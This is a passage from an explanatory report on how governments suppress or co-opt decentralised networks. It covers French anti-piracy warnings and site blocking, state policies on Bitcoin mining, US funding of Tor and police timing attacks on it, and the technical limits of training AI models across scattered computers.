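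In a simple comparison, people who thought detection was ten percentage points more likely were about one point less likely to use peer-to-peer networks. But this could reflect experience, because someone who has shared files for years without a warning will think the risk is low. The researchers therefore compared people according to whether they wrongly believed that Hadopi also monitored files swapped on USB sticks and hard drives. Those who believed this thought detection was more likely, and the researchers assumed that they were otherwise just as inclined to share files as everyone else. By this method, perceived risk had no significant effect on whether or how often people shared files.

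That assumption is questionable, because people who misunderstand the law so badly may have little interest in file sharing. The survey also found that people who wrongly believed that Hadopi monitored direct downloads were less likely to use them, perhaps because they feared punishment, or because regular downloaders knew better what the agency could see. Since everyone in the survey lived under the law, the survey cannot show how many of them would have shared files without the law. Arnold and colleagues also limit their conclusion that such schemes do not deter piracy to the period before much of the population has received a first warning and faces punishment for the next offence.

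Some people avoided the monitored networks but still got pirated files. *Digital files dealers and prohibition* (Dejean and Suire, 2014), which used another French survey from 2012, found that swapping files in person had become the most common way to exchange them. A group of confident users still downloaded through peer-to-peer networks and passed files on to friends, some of whom avoided these networks because they feared Hadopi. People already swapped files in person before the law, so the survey does not prove that Hadopi caused the practice. No agency can detect these exchanges by watching a swarm.

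A later study supports the finding on sales. According to TorrentFreak, Ruben Savelkoul of KU Leuven compared French download sales with those in Belgium and the Netherlands and found that French sales rose after the law. The gain was largest for the most popular artists, and for everyone else it faded over time. French buyers also bought a narrower range of music, possibly because they could no longer try unfamiliar artists for free.

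The evidence from other countries is less favourable. In 2014 the legal scholar Rebecca Giblin reviewed graduated response in France, New Zealand, Taiwan, South Korea, Britain, Ireland and the United States. As Dejean and Suire summarise it, she found little or no evidence that the schemes worked. The American scheme, which ended in 2017, was a private agreement under which five large internet providers sent up to six alerts and could then slow a customer's connection.

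### What happened to French file sharing?

Arcom says that 75% of the subscribers it warns at each stage do not reoffend. More precisely, investigators do not catch them again, which may say little about their behaviour. By May 2012, after about 20 months of warnings, 16.4% of the peer-to-peer users in the survey by Arnold and colleagues had received one. At a constant rate, the chance of receiving a warning in any six months was therefore

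1 − (1 − 0.164)^(6/20) ≈ 5%.

So about 95% of users would not have received a second warning within six months even if they had ignored the first. Heavy sharers are more likely than average to receive one, and detection rates have changed since 2012, but Arcom's 75% figure is poor evidence that people stopped sharing.

The long-term fall in peer-to-peer use is better documented. The figures in the table are Arcom's, except the 2009 total, which is calculated from the other two numbers in its column. Some people use more than one kind of source.

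| Illegal use in France | 2009 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer users | 8.3 million | 3.8 million | 2.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Users of all measured illegal sources | about 11.4 million | 15.0 million | 11.7 million | 7.6 million |
| Peer-to-peer users as a share of the total | 73% | 25% | 20% | 18% |

In the law's first nine years, peer-to-peer networks lost more than half their users, but the total number of people using illegal sources rose by about 3.6 million. By then, most of them used streaming and direct download sites, which the warnings did not cover. Arcom acknowledges that faster connections contributed to this shift, so some of it would have happened without the law. The law may have hastened the decline of BitTorrent in France, but it did not reduce piracy as a whole during those years.

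### Blocking one site, and blocking many

Most site blocks work through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. When a customer enters the name of a blocked site, the provider's DNS server does not return the site's numerical address. The customer can get around this by choosing another company's DNS server in the browser settings or by using a VPN. A block also has no effect on the swarm, so anyone who already has a torrent's identifier can keep downloading.

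In early 2012 a Dutch court ordered two internet providers, Ziggo and XS4ALL, to block The Pirate Bay, and other providers had to follow that spring. *Baywatch* (2014), by Joost Poort and colleagues, found that the block had no lasting effect on the percentage of the population that downloaded from illegal sources. The study used consumer surveys and a separate count of Dutch addresses in BitTorrent swarms. A small group of respondents said they had stopped or cut back, and the distribution of Dutch users in the swarms changed slightly. A Dutch appeals court lifted the block in January 2014, partly because it was ineffective, but providers had to restore it after a European ruling in 2017.

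Britain also blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, then 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), Danaher, Smith, Telang and Jonathan Hersh followed a panel of British internet users through all three rounds, comparing people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them.

Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal services. Its visitors went to other pirate sites or to sites offering VPNs. After several sites were blocked in 2014, however, affected users pirated less and used paid streaming services 7–12% more. The 2013 blocks had similar effects. These results fit Danaher and Smith's suggestion, made after Megaupload closed, that people may replace one lost site but give up after losing several.

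Heavy users of a site in one period tend to use it less in the next even without a block, because some of them were using it more than they usually do. This could make blocking look more effective at reducing piracy than it was, but it would not explain why the same people started using legal services more. The researchers' centre at Carnegie Mellon University has received funding from the American film studios' association, so an independent replication would be useful.

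France expanded its blocking after a law of October 2021 let Arcom extend a block to copies of a site without a new court case. By late 2025 providers had blocked more than 13,000 domain names. According to Arcom, the number of people watching illegal live streams, mostly of sport, fell by 70% between 2021 and 2025, after falling only 4% in the previous three years.

These figures may overstate the success, because they omit most illegal IPTV, which delivers pirated television channels over the internet for a small subscription, often through a box attached to the television. In a 2024 survey, 11% of French internet users, or about 6 million people, said they had used it. Two-thirds of them, about 4 million, had started in the previous three years. The measured pirate audience shrank by about the same number between 2021 and 2025. Many of those viewers may have switched to IPTV, but the overlap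 between the two groups is unknown, and people who said they had used IPTV may not use it regularly.

Some people also respond to blocking by finding ways around it. Arcom found that 66% of people who use illegal sources have a VPN or an alternative DNS service. Among all VPN users, 21% said a warning or a blocked site had prompted them to get a VPN.

### Blocks that hit the wrong sites

Pirate streams of live sport have to be blocked faster than films, because a block is of little use once the match is over. Courts and regulators have therefore allowed blocking by IP address as well as by domain name. But thousands of unrelated sites may share one IP address at a content delivery network such as Cloudflare, so blocking a pirate stream can also block those sites, as some attempts to block Tor have done.

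Since February 2024, copyright owners in Italy have been able to enter IP addresses and domain names in Piracy Shield, an automated system run by the communications regulator, AGCOM. Internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. In October 2024 the system blocked a domain that Google Drive needs for downloads, and Italians could not retrieve their files for several hours. Raffaele Sommese and colleagues, in *90th Minute* (2025), identified hundreds of legitimate websites that the system had made unreachable. In January 2026 AGCOM fined Cloudflare about €14 million for refusing to apply the blocks to its public DNS service.

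In December 2024 Spain's football league, LaLiga, obtained a court order that lets it have internet providers block IP addresses during matches. From February 2025 the blocked addresses included some belonging to Cloudflare, which made unrelated businesses' sites unavailable on match days. Cloudflare and a Spanish security conference, RootedCON, asked the court to cancel the order, but the court refused in March 2025. The following month the hosting company Vercel reported that the blocks were affecting its customers too.

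Overblocking on this scale is avoidable. Under a 2017 British order for the Premier League, providers blocked only listed servers and only during matches, and the league updated the list every week. But such checks take time and staff, and a pirate service can change addresses in minutes. TorrentFreak's *Automated Real-Time Pirate IPTV Blocking in France “Within Six Months”* reports that Arcom wants an automated system inspired by the British and Italian ones. Under a bill the French Senate passed in June 2025, Arcom's staff would supervise the system and could suspend improper blocks, but they would no longer check each site before it is blocked.

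The United States still had no special procedure for blocking piracy sites when the current Congress began in 2025. An earlier proposal, the Stop Online Piracy Act, failed in 2012 after large protests. Two bills introduced in 2025, the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act in the House and the Block BEARD Act in the Senate, would let copyright owners ask a federal court to order blocks on foreign piracy sites. Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

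### Did legal streaming do more?

Many people credit Netflix and Spotify, rather than the law, with the decline of file sharing. There is good evidence that the legal supply of programmes affects piracy. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (2010), by Danaher, Smith and colleagues, found that when the American television network NBC removed its programmes from iTunes in December 2007, illegal downloads of them rose by about 11% relative to those of rival networks' programmes.

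But cheap streaming does not stop everyone from sharing files. Miguel Godinho de Matos, Pedro Ferreira and Smith ran a randomised experiment with a telecommunications company, published in 2018 as *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy*. They gave some households that used BitTorrent 45 days of free access to a package of films and series. On average, these households were as likely to use BitTorrent as those without the package. Only households whose tastes matched the package cut back. They were 18% less likely to use BitTorrent, and their uploads fell by 45%.

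BitTorrent's share of internet traffic seems to support the streaming explanation. CacheLogic, a company that measured network traffic, estimated that share at about 35% in 2004. The network equipment company Sandvine reported that by 2018 file sharing made up about 3% of download traffic and 22% of upload traffic, and that nearly all of this file sharing used BitTorrent.

A falling share does not mean a falling volume, though. Cisco's estimates imply that total internet traffic grew about a hundredfold between 2004 and 2018. If BitTorrent's share fell from 35% to 3%, its volume became

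100 × 3 ÷ 35 ≈ 8.6 times

as large. The two companies measured different networks in different ways, so this is only a rough figure, but BitTorrent almost certainly carried more data in 2018 than in 2004. Its share fell because streaming video grew much faster. Part of the growth in volume reflects larger files, so it does not mean that there were nine times as many users.

The volume of BitTorrent uploads probably did fall after 2018. Sandvine put BitTorrent at about 4% of uploads on fixed networks in 2024, down from 22% in 2018. Total uploads would have had to grow more than fivefold in those six years to keep BitTorrent's volume constant, which is unlikely.

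Other forms of piracy were growing again by then. MUSO, a company that sells anti-piracy services, counted 130 billion visits to piracy websites worldwide in 2020, 229 billion in 2023 and 216 billion in 2024. Most were to streaming sites, which need no file-sharing software. Legal streaming also expanded over the same period, so the availability of legal services cannot be the whole explanation. One music subscription covers almost every popular song, but films and series are now divided among several services that have raised their prices. Television was the largest category in MUSO's count, which is consistent with people returning to piracy when a single subscription no longer gives them what they want.

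## When do states use these networks instead of suppressing them?

Some governments have licensed, taxed, owned or paid for Bitcoin mining or Tor because these networks can be useful to them, often while their police pursued some of the people on them. Mining uses so much electricity that large sites are easy to find and tax, and it produces money that foreign banks cannot block. Tor helps people in rival countries read what their governments forbid. File sharing earned governments very little, so they had no reason to protect it from music and film companies.

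### Kazakhstan: from blackouts to quotas

Kazakhstan had cheap power and loose rules when Chinese miners were looking for new sites in 2021. For *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, Estecahandy (2023) interviewed a sales manager whose company had just built a 180-megawatt site and who was getting dozens of calls a day from China. National electricity consumption rose by 8% that year, compared with the usual 1–2%. On 25 January 2022 the south of the country lost power for about twelve hours, as did Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, which share its grid. Miners contributed to the outage, but so did the age and poor condition of many of the power stations and lines, which dated from the Soviet era.

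The government responded with raids. In February officials shut down 202 megawatts of mining in five days, and by mid-March they had counted 106 closed farms, 51 of them closed by force. They publicly named several owners close to the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, including his brother, so the campaign also helped his successor weaken a rival clan.

Registering offered miners little protection. One small operator told Estecahandy that she had declared her farms in 2021 to pay the proper rate. Soon afterwards, police and the electricity company came to shut her down, and an officer laughed as he told her that they had found her through her declaration. Undeclared farms she knew of kept running.

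Kazakhstan then began to tax and license miners. In January 2022 it began charging them 1 tenge, about a fifth of a US cent, per kilowatt-hour. Since April 2023 miners have needed licences for both their sites and their machines. The 2023 law also required them to send at least 55% of their coins through services in Astana's financial centre, where the state can trace them.

Kazakhstan's latest scheme is only for large companies. The Astana Times's *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (2026) reports that since July 2026 "strategic" miners have been able to get price-capped electricity from a total quota of 300 megawatts. Applicants need at least 150 megawatts at a single address, so two minimum-size sites could use the entire quota. According to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan approves rules for strategic digital miners, ministry says*, power contracts can last ten years,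 and miners give the state's crypto reserve 10% of the coins left after electricity costs.

This will bring the state little money. With machines that use 15 joules per terahash, 300 megawatts supports about 20 EH/s, or 2% of the world's hashrate in October 2026. That would earn roughly 3,400 new bitcoins a year. If electricity takes 60% of the income, the state's 10% share of the rest is about 140 bitcoins. They would be worth $8 million at the end-of-June price of $58,500 reported by CoinGeek, a trade news site. The government may care more about attracting investment. Kazakhstan was among the leading mining countries just after China's ban, but by the third quarter of 2026 it had dropped out of the top ten.

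### Russia: a register that few miners join

Russia legalised Bitcoin mining in 2024 and opened a register of miners that November. Companies and sole traders that mine must register. Other individuals may mine without registering if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, enough to run two large machines continuously. All miners must report the coins they mine.

Most miners seem to have ignored the register. In February, the tax service counted just over 1,500 companies and sole traders on the register, plus 4,000 individuals within the limit, according to Ведомости's *ФНС сообщила о легализации свыше 5500 майнеров* (2026). The Russian news site SIA puts the presumed number of miners at 300,000. These figures suggest that fewer than 2% have complied, but many of the 300,000 probably own only a machine or two, so the register may cover a much larger share of the hashrate.

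Tax receipts have also been disappointing. Miners owed 567 million roubles (about $7 million) for 2025, according to РИА Новости's *ФНС назвала сумму налогов, которую заплатят майнеры криптовалют за 2025 год* (2026), compared with early estimates of about 6 billion. The tax service blamed low registration, a weak bitcoin price, higher electricity prices and high hashrate. The register then began to shrink, losing 375 participants in the first nine months of 2026, according to the business site RB.RU. Of these, 65% left by choice because mining had become less profitable.

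The Russian government bans mining where electricity is scarce. By June 2026 it had banned mining completely in ten regions until March 2031, according to Москва 24's *Криптомайнинг в Московском регионе предложили запретить с 1 июля* (2026). Seasonal and then year-round bans followed in parts of Siberia, and SIA reports that the restrictions freed 320 megawatts on the grid there. At the end of July the government added Moscow, the region around it and part of Kursk. BTC-ECHO's *Russland verbietet Bitcoin Mining bis 2032* notes that this ban also covers taking part in mining pools.

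Russia's tolerance of mining elsewhere makes more sense as trade policy than as tax policy. Russian companies use mined coins to pay foreign suppliers when sanctions block the usual bank payments. A law passed in July 2026 kept the ban on cryptocurrency payments inside Russia but made exceptions for foreign trade. Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, has called mining a hidden export. Russia's 17.2% of world hashrate in the third quarter of 2026 would produce about 28,000 new bitcoins a year, which belong to the miners. At the end-of-June price they would be worth $1.7 billion, more than two hundred times the tax due for 2025.

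### Iran: electricity into foreign currency

Iran legalised mining as an industry in July 2019. Sanctions make it hard for the country to sell its oil and gas or be paid in dollars, but it can burn gas in a power station, mine bitcoins with the electricity and spend them abroad. From October 2020 the government required licensed miners to supply their coins to the central bank, which used them to pay for imports.

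Iran has an estimated 2–5% of world hashrate, according to VnEconomy's *Iran ước chiếm khoảng 2*, though much of the industry is hidden. At March 2026 prices, that share would bring in $240–600 million a year. Mining probably supplied only a small part of the more than $3 billion that addresses linked to the Revolutionary Guards received in 2025. NDTV's *The Secret Loophole Helping Iran Fire Missiles At Israel And US* describes mining as generating billions for the state, but the figures it cites, including that $3 billion, cover all cryptocurrency flows.

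NDTV also quotes a cost of $1,300 to mine one bitcoin in Iran. Mining a bitcoin takes about 770,000 kilowatt-hours with efficient machines at the October 2026 hashrate, so this cost implies electricity at less than a fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Only a heavily subsidised or stolen supply is that cheap. The miner's large profit therefore comes partly from whoever pays for the power station.

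Cheap electricity also attracts unlicensed miners, whose coins the state does not receive. In late 2025 the head of Tehran's power distribution company said that more than 95% of Iran's mining machines were unlicensed. In May 2021, President Hassan Rouhani responded to blackouts by banning all mining, including licensed mining, for four months.

Iran has since taken a harder line on unlicensed mining. In June 2026 the authorities offered rewards for tips about it (Combs, 2026, *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn*). According to the Russian news agency Prime, on 2 December parliament approved the first article of a bill under which unlicensed miners would pay two to four times the cost of the energy they used and lose their equipment, with prison possible for repeat offenders. The bill had not yet become law.

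### Bhutan: the state as miner

In Bhutan the state mined Bitcoin itself, so it did not have to co-opt anyone. The country's hydropower plants produce more electricity in summer than it can use and too little in winter. In 2019 the state holding company, Druk Holding and Investments, began using the surplus to mine. In 2023 it added a 100-megawatt site at Gedu, built with the mining company Bitdeer.

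Bhutan's reserve peaked at nearly 13,000 bitcoins in late 2024. Bitcoinist's *Bhutan Transfers $8 Million In Bitcoin Amid Ongoing Bitcoin Liquidation* (2026) reports that it was down to about 3,100 by May 2026 and that wallets linked to the country had received no large deposit for over a year. Bhutan may therefore have stopped mining.

Bhutan's bitcoin sales are hard to reconcile with the king's pledge in December 2025 to give 10,000 mined bitcoins to a new city, Gelephu, as a long-term reserve (Business Bhutan's *Bhutan’s Digital Assets*). Bhutan sold about $230 million of bitcoin, or about 3,000 coins, between January and mid-May, so its known wallets held only about 6,000 at the start of the year. It may have other wallets that analysts have not identified.

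In February 2026, Druk proposed another use for the electricity, an AI data centre estimated to cost $10 million per megawatt, according to The Bhutanese's *DHI proposes AI Data Center powered entirely by renewable energy*. A state that mines only to use up spare power has no reason to continue once someone offers more for that power than mining earns.

### Why Beijing banned what local officials wanted

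These cases suggest that a government is more likely to co-opt a network when it can tax the activity, detect it from its electricity use, or use it against a rival. But China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, even though its mining industry had met the first two conditions better than any other.

The third condition helps explain why. Russia and Iran value mined coins because the coins bypass the international banking system. China exports far more than it imports and has plenty of foreign currency, but it limits how much money its citizens may take abroad. For Beijing, the coins are mainly a way for Chinese savings to leave the country. The government was also trying to reduce coal use.

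Local officials and power companies have their own interests. A remote province may have wind farms, dams or half-empty data centres and too few customers for them. In November 2025 Reuters quoted a Bitcoin miner in Xinjiang who said that much of the region's energy could not be sent elsewhere, so people used it for mining. A state power company that would otherwise waste the electricity has good reason to sell it without asking how the customer uses it.

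The best-documented case of official support is Xiao Yi, formerly the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province. Between 2017 and 2021 he helped a mining company with money and electricity, and had officials falsify statistics to hide how much power it used. At one point the company used about a tenth of the city's electricity. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023, mostly for taking bribes. His support began when mining was legal, so the case is only indirect evidence about official support for miners since the ban.

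It exposes a weakness in the second condition. Beijing can detect a mining farm from its power use only if the people who read the meters report it honestly, and some of them profit from the farm. Mining may therefore continue in China as much because of local protection as because miners are good at hiding.

### Why the US government pays for Tor

The US Naval Research Laboratory developed onion routing, Tor's basic method, in the 1990s. The navy wanted its people to be able to use the internet without revealing who they were. If only American officials had used the network, any connection from it would have revealed that the user was an American official, so the navy needed other people to use it too.

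The US government later also had a foreign policy reason to support Tor. The State Department and the Open Technology Fund, a non-profit that depends on federal money, have paid for work on Tor because it helps people in countries such as Iran and China evade censorship. In 2012 the US government provided about 80% of the Tor Project's $2 million budget. In the year to June 2024 its share was about 35%, mainly because other income had grown.

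That money became less reliable in 2025. The Trump administration froze most foreign-aid grants in January, and in March the agency that finances the Open Technology Fund cancelled its grant. The fund sued, and the agency reversed the decision within weeks.

Tor would keep running if it lost all of this funding, because volunteers run the relays and the code is public. But paid developers wrote many of the fixes that restored access to Tor in Russia and Iran after new blocks. With fewer paid developers, each block would probably last longer.

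### How police identify people on Tor

While some US agencies paid for Tor, others were trying to unmask its users. A National Security Agency presentation that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 said, "We will never be able to de-anonymize all Tor users all the time." It added that manual analysis could identify a very small fraction of them.

Police have often taken over websites that people reach through Tor, which lets them identify users without defeating Tor's encryption. In 2015 the FBI ran Playpen, a child abuse site, for about two weeks and sent visitors code that made their computers reveal their real IP addresses. In 2017 Dutch police secretly ran Hansa, a drug market, for nearly a month and collected about 10,000 buyers' delivery addresses.

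Attacks on the network itself usually rely on timing. Tor hides a message's content and route but delivers it within a second or so, so someone who watches both ends of a connection can match a burst of data entering the network with a burst leaving it. The watcher can run relays or monitor the carriers that serve them. The concentration of exit traffic on the Dutch network SURF would make monitoring carriers easier.

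In the first half of 2014, someone, almost certainly researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, ran 115 relays with about 6.4% of Tor's entry capacity. They used the relays to identify people visiting hidden services, which are sites reachable only through Tor. A federal judge later confirmed that the university's work on Tor had revealed a suspect's address, that the Defense Department had funded the work, and that the FBI had obtained the result by subpoena.

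The German public broadcaster NDR reported a newer case in September 2024. Between 2019 and 2021, police had used timing analysis to find an administrator of Boystown, another child abuse site. He was using Ricochet, a chat program that works through Tor, and police identified the relay through which he entered Tor. The internet provider Telefónica then checked which of its customers were connecting to that relay.

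The odds favour a patient watcher in such a case. Tor software keeps the same entry relay for months, but older versions chose the next relay afresh for each circuit. Suppose police run 5% of the capacity available for that second position. They contact the suspect repeatedly, so that his software keeps building circuits, and look for their own messages' timing on their relays. The chance that at least one of 60 circuits goes through a police relay next to his entry relay is

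1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

That relay can see the entry relay's address.

The Tor Project replied that the man had apparently used a long-retired version of Ricochet. Newer versions choose the second relay from a small set that they keep for days. With a set of four, the chance that it includes a police relay is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. Sending more messages does not raise that chance until the set changes. The project also said that people could keep using Tor Browser safely, but it had not seen the documents behind the report.

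Members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had seen some of them and thought they strongly suggested repeated, successful timing analysis. The two accounts are compatible. Police identified someone who used outdated software and stayed reachable for long periods. Someone who only reads websites through Tor is harder to identify, because outsiders cannot make that person's software build circuits on demand.

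### What miners give up for a licence

Government support makes Bitcoin harder to shut down worldwide. Russia and Iran use it to get around American sanctions, so they are unlikely to join an American campaign against it, and the US government wants more mining at home. Bitcoin has therefore survived partly because states are rivals, which makes its survival weaker evidence than it seems that the network could withstand states that agreed to suppress it.

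Official approval can leave an individual miner worse off, because the state learns where the machines are from a licence or tax report. Russia's tax service compares miners' reports with those of the companies that host their machines, according to the accounting site Klerk, and was planning criminal penalties for unregistered mining as of March 2026. When the government closed Moscow to mining that July, registered companies had to stop too.

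A host government can also try to decide which payments its miners confirm. It could require every licensed miner to use a government-accredited pool like the one CoinGeek describes in Kazakhstan. Licensed miners could then no longer choose which payments their machines confirm, though miners in other countries would still confirm any payment the pool left out.

Miners who want to keep that choice can stay unregistered, but then they need small sites, a discreet electricity supplier and often a friendly official.

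## Why is training an AI model harder to disperse than mining or file sharing?

Unregistered Bitcoin miners can work from small, scattered sites because their machines hardly need to communicate. Computer scientists call such work embarrassingly parallel, meaning that machines can do the pieces separately and in any order. Training an AI model is usually tightly coupled, so the machines must repeatedly exchange results before any can continue.

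An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. For people with scattered computers, copying a model's weights is about as easy as sharing a film, running the model is somewhat harder, and training a new one is much harder than either.

### Copying and running a model

A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 20-gigabyte file. BitTorrent can distribute it like any other large file. At 100 megabits per second the transfer takes

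20 × 10^9 × 8 bits ÷ 10^8 bits per second = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. A government that wanted to withdraw a popular model after its release would be in much the same position as a studio trying to withdraw a popular film.

The work of running a model also divides easily among computers, because one user's question doesn't depend on another's. A thousand computers that each hold a copy can serve a thousand users without contacting one another. But a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, several times what a home graphics processor (GPU) can hold, so several machines have to share one copy.

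BigScience's *Petals* does this with volunteers, who each load part of the model. It produces up to six tokens (words or parts of words) per second with Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each token depends on the ones before it, so data must pass through all the machines before work on the next token can start. Six tokens per second is fast enough for a chat, but an AI agent working on a program would need more than four and a half hours to write 100,000 tokens.

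### Why the machines have to combine their updates

Training usually begins with random parameters and repeats four steps, often more than a hundred thousand times:

1. The model predicts each next token in a batch of text.
2. The computer measures how wrong the predictions were. This number is the loss.
3. It calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger.
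4. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

Each round starts from the parameters the previous round produced, so the rounds must run in sequence. Machines can share the work within a round. In data parallelism, each machine holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The machines then average their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical.

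Letting every machine train alone and averaging the results at the end would be simpler, but the average can be far worse than the individual models. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is four times the input. If one machine arrives at a = b = 2 and another at a = b = −2, both models give the right answer, but their average is a = b = 0, which gives zero for every input. Large models also have many different settings that work equally well, so copies that train apart for too long may not merge into anything useful.

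Miners don't need to merge their work. A pool sends each machine a job of about a kilobyte, and the machine makes trillions of guesses with it, returning a few bytes when a guess is good enough. A failed guess gives no hint about where to look next, so miners would gain nothing by sharing their failures. If one miner's connection drops, the others can keep working.

In conventional training, one slow or broken machine stalls all the others. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Meta could restart from a saved copy each time because it controlled all the hardware. A network of volunteers may lose a participant every few minutes, so it would spend most of its time restarting.

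### How long would the updates take to send?

A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so for the 10-billion-parameter model it is another 20 gigabytes. In conventional training, machines exchange it at every step. Links between servers in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes per second, so each exchange takes about a second. At 100 megabits per second it takes 27 minutes, and sending the gradients for 100,000 steps would take five years.

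There are two obvious ways to reduce this. Cutting each number from sixteen bits to four shrinks the update to 5 gigabytes, which takes 400 seconds to send. If the machines also send an update only once every 500 steps, the cost is

400 ÷ 500 = 0.8 seconds per step,

and the whole run needs about 22 hours of sending.

This calculation leaves out several problems, starting with memory. Besides the parameters themselves, training has to store gradients and running averages for each one. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 160 gigabytes for this model, which is far more than a home GPU can hold.

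The machines also have to combine their updates as well as send them. In the usual method, ring all-reduce, each of n machines sends

2 × (n − 1) ÷ n × the size of the update,

which is nearly 10 gigabytes in a large group, so the 0.8 seconds becomes 1.6. If everyone waits for the slowest participant, a single connection of 20 megabits per second raises it to 8.

Dishonest participants are harder to catch in distributed training than in mining or file sharing. A miner's answer and a piece of a BitTorrent file are both quick to check. But nobody knows the correct update to a model in advance, so somebody has to run the model to see whether a proposed update improves it.

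### Training with fewer and smaller messages

The best-known method of reducing communication is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. Each worker, which may be one machine or a whole cluster, trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The workers then average the changes in their parameters and use that average to update a shared model, from which they all start the next round. The copies drift apart during each round, but usually not far enough to cause the problem with a and b.

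*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a model with 150 million parameters, measuring perplexity, which is lower when the model is less uncertain about the next token. Eight workers that communicated every 500 steps reached a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from conventional training with the same number of steps and the same total computation. Conventional training reached 14.72 when it spread that computation over eight times as many successive steps, but this took eight times as long.

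Adding more workers soon helped very little. Going from 8 workers to 64 used eight times as much computing power but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. In mining, by contrast, eight times as many machines make eight times as many guesses.

The early experiments also started from a partly trained model. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated the comparison with a model trained from scratch, which caught up with conventional training only at the end, after 88,000 steps. It also trained a model across three countries.

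Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025) estimates what this costs at larger scales. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), it calculates that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to dividing the computing power by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the penalty for n workers is

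1.5^(log₈ n),

or about 6 for 10,000 workers. That is a long extrapolation from eight, and the true penalty could be much larger or smaller.

Later methods compress the updates more heavily. SparseLoCo divides an update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the average is

64 × 14 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter,

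about 146 times less than the usual 32. The machine saves what it did not send and adds most of it to its next update.

### Splitting the model between machines

All these methods require every worker to hold the whole model. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only a few of the model's layers, processes a batch, and passes its results to the machine with the next layers. Corrections travel back through the machines in reverse order. A home GPU can then help train a model too large for its memory, but the machines have to exchange data for every batch.

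Compression helps here too. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports a method that reduces each transfer between machines from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. At 100 megabits per second, that cuts the time from eleven seconds to less than a fifth of a second. Epoch AI points out that machines also spend a smaller share of their time waiting when they train larger models, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the computation.

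The best demonstration so far with home equipment, by Avraham and colleagues, used a pipeline. Over 40 days in 2026, the company Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 contributed machines, most with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed 63% as many tokens as a data centre with the same nominal computing power would have, and the finished model was nearly as good as a conventionally trained one. Pluralis had earlier trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with more than 1,700 consumer GPUs.

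The Pluralis network was dispersed but still centralised, because a single program called the Authorizer admitted every machine and assigned it to a part of the model. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever holds all the weights, but Pluralis's servers saved the training state, so the company could presumably have assembled the full set.

### The largest runs over the internet

Claims about the "largest" run often count only parameters, which can mislead, because a huge model with very little training is useless. A better measure is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, which is roughly

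6 × parameters × training tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Hardware | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 data-centre GPUs | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 groups of at least 8 data-centre GPUs | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | Anyone the Authorizer admitted |
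| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 data-centre GPUs | The developer's rented machines only |

Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table but used about 1/700 as much computing as Covenant-72B. Its developer, Macrocosmos, stopped training after two days because of the cost. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, so Orion would need about 2 trillion. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, processing them would take seven years. Cruz presents the run as a test of the system and doesn't claim to have produced a useful model.

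In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 107 billion parameters on 160 GPUs. They slowed the connections between the GPUs to 1 gigabit per second, so the experiment only simulated training over the internet. After 4,000 steps the loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for conventional training. They call the difference negligible, but it means a perplexity (e^loss) of 67 instead of 49. Their method was 357 times faster than conventional training over the same slowed connections, but that figure doesn't measure its speed against training in a data centre. 0G, a company that promotes DiLoCoX, itself describes it as a framework and Covenant-72B as a model.

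Covenant-72B is the largest well-documented training run over the open internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues report in *Covenant-72B* (2026) that the model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's similar-sized 2023 model, Llama 2. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, but it was trained on only about half as much text. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

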